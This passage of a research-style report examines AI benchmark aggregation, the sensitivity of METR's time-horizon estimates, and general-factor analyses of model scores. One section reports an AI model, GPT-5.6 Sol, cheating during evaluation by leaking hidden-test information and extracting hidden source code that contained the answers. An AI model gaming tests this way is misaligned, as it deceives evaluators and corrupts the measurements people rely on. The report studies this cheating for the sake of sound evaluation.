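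Their sample verdicts also combine the faculties, because they judge a system only by its weakest faculty. If a system is below the human median in even one faculty, they conclude that it has significant cognitive weaknesses. If it is above the median in all ten, they consider it likely to do well in many real-world contexts. A system in the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though they would want further checks before drawing conclusions. The generalised mean also reduces to the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity.

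Most people would have a "significant weakness" under these verdicts, since about half of the sample is below the median in any given faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten (calculated for this report). Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher, but it cannot exceed one half. Calling this requirement "human-level" would therefore be misleading, because beating the median in every faculty is much harder than matching a typical person. It may still be a sensible requirement for AGI, which is supposed to cover the whole range of human abilities.

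The framework is still a plan, and its published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

### When the tests vote

A profile of domain scores is enough to rank two systems only when one is at least as good as the other in every domain, as GPT-5 is compared with GPT-4. Otherwise, a leaderboard needs a rule for ranking them. One rule that avoids averages is to rank one model above another if it does better on more of the tests.

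This can fail with only three models and three tests. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from published results on the formal logic questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The three "tests" are accuracy, response time and answer length, and shorter is better for the last two.

| Place | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
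| First | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three measures, so ranking them by majority produces a cycle with no top model. Three ability tests that ordered the models this way would also produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of models and measures and counted a subject if they found a single cycle, so the result doesn't mean that most comparisons are circular.

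Many leaderboards instead use the mean win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tests and opponents. This always produces a ranking, but the order of two models can depend on a third. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tests, in which models 1 and 2 are tied with 10 wins each. A fourth model is then added, which beats model 1 on three tests and model 2 on none. Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16 (recalculated for this report, because the paper has 17), even though the order of models 1 and 2 is unchanged on every test.

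Real leaderboards can behave the same way. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average place in accuracy, time and length, and Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was faster than Claude but less accurate than all the other models, Claude dropped to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such problems have no general solution. His theorem covers any rule that turns several rankings of three or more candidates into one. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

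- It gives a consistent ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every test puts A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests order A and B, and not on other candidates.

Majority voting breaks the first condition and the mean win rate breaks the last.

The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, including the AGI score, because averages reflect how far one model leads another as well as which one leads. But averages assume that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. Suppose model A scores 90% and 60% on two tests and model B scores 70% and 75%. A leads on average, by 75% to 72.5%. Now suppose that random answers replace half of the first test's key, so that every model scores 25% on those questions. A still wins the first test, by 57.5% to 47.5%,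 but B now leads on average, by 61.25% to 58.75% (calculated for this report). The random answers halved the gap between the models on the first test, which reduced that test's influence on the average ranking.

Zhang and Hardt used changes of this kind to measure how stable real benchmarks are. For benchmarks that average scores, they looked for changes that would alter the overall ranking as much as possible while keeping the order of models on every test. For benchmarks that combine rankings, they added weaker models. They then compared each benchmark's stability with its diversity, meaning how much its tests disagree about which models are better. Across 18 benchmarks, those with more diversity were less stable. When diversity is plotted against stability, no benchmark did better than the straight line between a benchmark that repeats one test and one whose rankings are random.

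If all the tests in a benchmark rank models the same way, their weights don't affect the overall ranking. A test of general intelligence has to include different abilities, so it can't achieve stability by repeating one test. But Zhang and Hardt measured the largest changes they could find, rather than those that occur in normal use. They observed the trade-off between diversity and stability in existing benchmarks, and it doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem.

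Gordienko and colleagues respond to the theorem itself by arguing that a benchmark only has to handle the combinations of rankings its tests produce, not every conceivable one. Majority voting works, for example, if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. Leaderboard makers can check for it before relying on majority voting, though it may no longer hold once a new model is added.

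A ranking rule needs to be hard to rig as well as stable. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests' data a developer would have to include in training to put a given model at the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 reasoning tasks, the median across models was 13 tasks if the leaderboard used average scores and 22 if it used the mean win rate. Mean win rate was the hardest rule to rig, even though adding an irrelevant model can change how it ranks the others.

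## How far do modelling choices move a time-horizon estimate?

METR's time horizon also reduces many task results to one number. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and reads the horizon off the curve, rather than averaging the results or counting wins. The horizon therefore depends on the shape of the curve, the choice of tasks and the treatment of suspicious runs. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 to more than 270 hours.

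### From task results to hours

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, which take a skilled person from a second to more than 20 hours. For most of them, METR pays professionals in the relevant field to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

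METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the chance is

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. The 50% horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* = *h*. The slope *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the model's actual results most probable. Many tasks resemble one another, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

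The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours if the slope is 0.6, and 2.1 hours if it is 0.8. The table shows the chance of success for two models that share a 50% horizon of 12 hours (calculated for this report).

| Task length for a person | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.5% |
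| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 71% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 36% |

METR fits each model's curve with only two numbers, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors warns that improving at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Success on those tasks makes the fitted curve shallower.

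### Claude Opus 4.6 under different assumptions

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much its time-horizon estimates depend on modelling choices. Much of it concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. Few tasks in the suite were hard enough to challenge this model, so the assumptions affected the model's estimate more than they affected those of weaker models.

METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which penalised steep slopes (a common technique called regularisation) and so made all the curves too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve usually means a longer 50% horizon. For example, if a model completes 70% of four-hour tasks, a curve through that point reaches 50% at 11.5 hours with a slope of 0.8, but at 16.4 hours with a slope of 0.6 (calculated for this report). Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by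 up to 20%, with Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to 12.

Failures on easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a single failure there greatly worsens its fit. A failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success adds ten times as much to the fitting loss as a failure on a task with a predicted 50% chance (calculated for this report).

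In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at a task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A model's headline figure, the 50% horizon, could therefore fall because the model became more reliable on easy tasks. Opus 4.6 was the only model for which METR found a substantial drop in the 50% horizon.

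METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so an occasional failure on an easy task affects the fit less. Another gives all models the same slope. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR compared these methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The version with a common slope predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes (calculated for this report from METR's figures). This is a good but not conclusive reason to suspect that 12 hours is too high, because most tasks in the suite are much shorter than eight hours, and a method can predict those well without being right about the long ones.

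About 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, so a developer could have trained on them. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of this drop comes from five public machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts at four of them, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in between 0 and 50%.

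Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is very good at this kind of optimisation problem. If so, the private-only estimate is no more accurate than the full one, and a handful of tasks can legitimately change the estimate by almost five hours.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR therefore tried capping all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. It also added artificial noise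 to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate by 36%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. Figures marked ≈ were calculated for this report from METR's percentages.

| Treatment of the results | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min | ≈ 1 h 10 min |
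| Success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Same slope for all models | ≈ 8 h 20 min | ≈ 1 h 36 min |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | ≈ 51 min |
| Private tasks only, with noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

METR concludes that most reasonable variations lower the 50% horizon but keep it inside the confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. This is only partly reassuring, because the intervals don't cover an error that pushes most estimates the same way. METR calculates them by resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random, so they reflect chance differences in which tasks the suite contains.

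Some omitted factors would raise the estimates, however. METR ignores failed human attempts because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But a person who gives up after five hours has shown that the task probably takes longer than that. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase of that size could cancel most of the reduction from a common slope or from the noise correction, but it is hard to be sure without making all the changes in one analysis.

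### The choice of tasks

METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and its change of task suite in January 2026 supports this view. When the suite went from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to its new testing software.

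The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but none longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. The long-task end of a strong model's curve therefore depends on a few tasks, most of which have only estimated lengths. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

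The estimate also depends on whose task times are used. METR's contractors are skilled, but they lack the background knowledge of someone who works on the project every day, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert in their usual job. Top engineers would also be faster. But using an arithmetic mean instead of a geometric mean would make the average times about 25% longer. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

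### What if the model cheats?

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same kind of agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

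| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Sol's highest estimate is at least 24 times its lowest, compared with 2.2 times for Opus 4.6 in the earlier table (both ratios calculated for this report). The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

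Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether Sol will do a task as instructed. But it may understate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success is much harder to defend, because finding an answer key takes a different skill from doing the work. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The curve must then extend far beyond the longest task in the suite, which is why the interval is so wide.

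All three estimates also depend on METR catching the cheating. Automatic checks flag suspicious runs and people review them, but any cheating that both miss counts as a success. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable given the poor data. But if the trend helps to determine which estimate for Sol is believable, Sol's horizon can't also count as independent evidence for the trend.

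### How fast is the horizon growing?

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of leading models' time horizons, plotted against their release dates. The doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the fit. The results below for METR's old and new suites are from its January 2026 table, and the yearly growth factors were calculated for this report.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Growth per year | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year |
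|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest its pre-2023 models on the new suite, so both figures for the whole period use the original estimates for those models.

The faster growth since 2024 could be a lasting acceleration or a temporary burst, and the few years of data fit both. The evidence that growth has sped up also depends on which task suite is used. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 excludes the long-run figure of 196 days with the new tasks (107 to 161 days) but not with the old ones (129 to 211 days).

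METR defends its exponential trend by saying that it fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date). METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would require. However, it compared the exponential with lines and hyperbolas on models released up to March 2025, before much of the recent fast growth. The comparison supports an exponential trend for 2019 to early 2025 but can't show which trend the horizon has followed since.

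In the January note, the METR author says that the slope of the long-run trend was always more important than the exact horizon of any model. An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor changes every horizon but not the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports the author's view, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At one doubling every 131 days, the difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 equals only about five months of progress (calculated for this report).

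The defence is weaker if the errors grow with task length. The METR author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the rise is only 5.5 doublings, and the doubling time increases from 131 days to about 155 (a rough calculation for this report). ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would also bias the estimate. Their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so the estimate would understate the horizon's growth.

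The long-run trend is much better supported than the trend since 2024. The long-run estimate covers horizons from seconds to hours, so a twofold error makes little difference. The recent estimate covers a much smaller range and fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection to growth rates of this kind in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way degrees Celsius always represent the same change in temperature. Doubling the time horizon from one minute to two may take a larger or much smaller advance than doubling it from eight hours to sixteen. METR's trend can show how quickly the time horizon is growing, but it can't show by itself that ability is growing exponentially.

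### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a person would need for a task. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it does not have an even chance on every 12-hour task. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

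Handing over every task shorter than the horizon would also be a mistake. The METR author notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require far more tasks, with almost no errors in them. If 2% of tasks were broken, even a perfect model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. The fitted curve can't provide a reliable 99% horizon either, because the result depends heavily on the slope. For a 12-hour horizon, the curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds at a slope of 0.6 and 2.3 minutes at a slope of 0.8 (calculated for this report).

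Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, a task's length may be a poor guide to its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. The METR author doesn't know why the two were uncorrelated.

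The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas real jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

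Data from inside OpenAI illustrate the gap between 50% and 80% horizons. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 (calculated for this report, using the middle of each time range on a logarithmic scale). The 80% figures are especially rough because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the data.

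In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that METR's benchmark and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predict. OpenAI's result of 2 hours 13 minutes is well below the 11.3 hours that METR's strictest rule gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which supports his claim that the benchmark overstates ability. But a rough estimate of OpenAI's 50% horizon still doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend. The same data can therefore suggest rapid progress at 50% and slow progress at 80%. Neither result contradicts METR's measurements, because OpenAI's tasks, agents and standard of success were all different.

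METR has begun to use other kinds of task. In September 2026, it based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

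Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are hard to express in hours, because a model that lacks the judgement for a task may fail it however short it is.

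## Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Most benchmarks rank models in a similar order, even though performance on long tasks and judgement diverged in METR's latest tests. Without this general agreement, one number could not sum up a model. Epoch AI compared benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The methods note on the same page swaps these two figures.) The difference is small either way, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fair guide to its rank in coding.

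### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains why people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. General factors that researchers extract from independently built sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95.

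The pattern is well established, but psychologists still dispute its cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. Others think abilities help one another develop. On either account, the general factor summarizes the scores, as an average does, but doesn't cause them.

### The same analysis for AI models

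To look for a general factor in AI, researchers treat models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If that sum accounts for 90% of the variation, a single number per model is nearly enough to reconstruct the whole table of scores.

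Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose study Krakauer summarises, sorted 12 benchmarks into four broad abilities and found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models. They called it "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models. This may exaggerate the agreement between benchmarks, since it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on the rest.

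Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | about 66% |
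| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores each | Created since 2023 | Principal components, gaps filled | about 50% |
| Krakauer, core tests | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Krakauer, release-date trend removed | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 77% |
| Krakauer, one more test | 9 | 6 | Principal components | 62% |

The last figure is this report's own calculation from Krakauer's results. His sixth test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test. Adding it cut the sample to nine models and lowered the share by 28 points. It also changed what the factor represents, because the coding test's weight fell from 0.45 to 0.20.

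These percentages are hard to compare with one another or with the human figure, because the first component's share depends partly on the number of tests and the sample size. If every pair of *K* tests correlates at *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 63% for four tests but 51% for 39 (calculated for this report). Small samples also raise the share. Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on five tests to remove any real relation between the tests, and the first component still reached about 58% in one shuffle out of twenty. A higher percentage for AI is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that AI has a "stronger" general factor than people.

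### General ability, or just newer and larger models?

Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with arithmetic skill because older children tend to have bigger feet and be better at arithmetic. Scores on two benchmarks can correlate for a similar reason, because newer models tend to score higher on both. Suppose that, of two models released in the same year, the one better at coding is always worse at vision. Coding and vision scores can still correlate across several years of models if both improve over time.

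| Year | Model | Coding | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | 40% | 50% |
| 2023 | B | 50% | 40% |
| 2024 | C | 60% | 70% |
| 2024 | D | 70% | 60% |
| 2025 | E | 80% | 90% |
| 2025 | F | 90% | 80% |

Across all six models, the two scores correlate at 0.83. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of model ability could also raise its own correlations. Its data on METR's time horizon, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher.

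Krakauer controlled for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. So release date explains part of the general factor but not most of it.

Size and budget remain possible explanations. A very large model will usually do better on everything than a small, cheap one released in the same month. Krakauer has parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models and does not correct for size, so the remaining 77% may still reflect how much developers spent on each model. The factor would still be real in that case, but it would be a poor guide to how two equally large models differ.

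Krakauer found that the general factor explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. He thinks developers had begun to specialise. However, each group has only seven models, and rising scores could also explain the fall. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a test, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between them, which lowers correlations even if nobody specialises. His figure for the most recent models, 64%, comes from four models on four tests, which is too little data to support any conclusion.

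He also reports that once he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign that skills trade off against one another. But the factor gives his five tests almost equal weight, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to roughly zero. Five such scores correlate at −0.25 on average, whatever the models (calculated for this report). Two pairs that stayed positively correlated are more interesting than the average: competition mathematics and graduate science, at 0.59, and arithmetic and coding, at 0.53.

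Even if a general factor survived every correction, its cause would still be unclear. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but customers want all of them, so all the scores rise together. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker component, which was only borderline significant. Claude models score high on it. They are good at carrying out tasks with software and less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic is known to work on. An unusual test that no developer had prepared for would be more informative, but Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a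 model because they don't know what was in its training data.

### Do tests of different abilities measure different things?

If one factor dominates, a test of reasoning may measure much the same thing as a test of knowledge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They tested whether benchmarks for the same ability agree with each other more than with benchmarks for other abilities. Benchmarks for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension often did not, and only summarisation was distinct from the other abilities.

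They also predicted individual answers they had held back from each pair of benchmarks, first assuming that each model had one ability for both benchmarks and then assuming a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved the score by 0.016 for two reasoning tests and by 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct in these models, the improvement should have been clearly larger for the reasoning and knowledge pair.

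The method can detect a difference between benchmarks when there is one. The improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark measured whether models refuse harmful requests and the other measured whether they refuse harmless ones. Models that do well on the first tend to do badly on the second.

Desai and colleagues obtained similar results for models released before and after October 2024, so release date is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the open models in their sample range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not remove the general dimension before comparing abilities. Reasoning and knowledge might be easier to tell apart among models of similar size. For now, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular.

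### The model behind the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes the single dimension explicit. For a model with capability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*, Ho and colleagues predict

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88% and a model one unit below it 12%. With a slope of 4, these scores become 98% and 2%. A benchmark with a steep slope therefore separates models well, but only over a narrow range of capability.

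Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the real scores. Those scores cover 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs (calculated for this report). The method can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because these have few high scores.

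Under this formula, a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The index therefore can't represent one model being better than another at coding but worse at vision, and treats one of the two results as error. Suppose a coding test and a vision test both have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. Model P scores 50% on both, and model Q scores 88% on coding and 12% on vision. Both models get a capability of 2, although Q would be the better choice for a coding job.

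The number of benchmarks of each kind also affects the scores. Splitting the coding test into two halves and entering them separately raises Q's capability to 2.26 and leaves P's at 2, even though no model has answered a new question (calculated for this report, assuming that difficulty and slope don't change). On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, leading models gained about 0.55 a year, so the split would be equivalent to almost six months of progress. Ho and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest fitting the formula to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions.

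The index fits some benchmarks better than others. Among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. The errors are partly systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because each benchmark helps determine the index. The index's relation to METR's time horizons is somewhat better evidence. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had time horizons, tested it on the rest, and found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But the models were released over several years, so some of this agreement comes from their release dates.

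### Agreement is lowest at the top

Benchmarks agree least about which of the best few models is ahead, which is what most people who consult a leaderboard want to know. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) studied benchmark agreement testing, in which the makers of a new benchmark check its ranking against an established one. It used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.6 means that they agree on 80% of pairs.

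Agreement depended heavily on which benchmarks were compared. AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers, but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure similar abilities. Agreement also depended on which models were included, ranging from about 0.65 to 0.99 between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. It was lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among models picked at random, and the top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks.

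Chance alone could produce this pattern. Suppose two tests measure the same ability, each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. The tests correlate at 0.99 among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but at only 0.5 among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points (calculated for this report). So disagreement about the top three doesn't show that the benchmarks measure different things.

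Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a new benchmark with a combination of several established ones, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and reporting agreement separately for closely ranked models. Together, these steps cut the spread of their results by about two thirds. They would count a benchmark as agreeing with the others unless its correlation is more than one standard deviation below the typical value. If benchmarks generally agreed poorly, one with poor agreement would still pass. Their data end in January 2024, before any of the models now in use, but the effect of closely matched scores doesn't depend on how recent the models are.

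### Astra and Fable 5.1 in September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out within days of each other at the start of September 2026. Which model ranked higher depended on the measure and, for one index, on the day it was checked.

| Measure, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 (the highest value) | No higher than 167 |
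| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| GDP.pdf (4 September) | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1.1 (3 September) | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 (7 September) | 53 | 53 |

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions. GDP.pdf tests whether a model can answer professional questions from long documents. An answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion.

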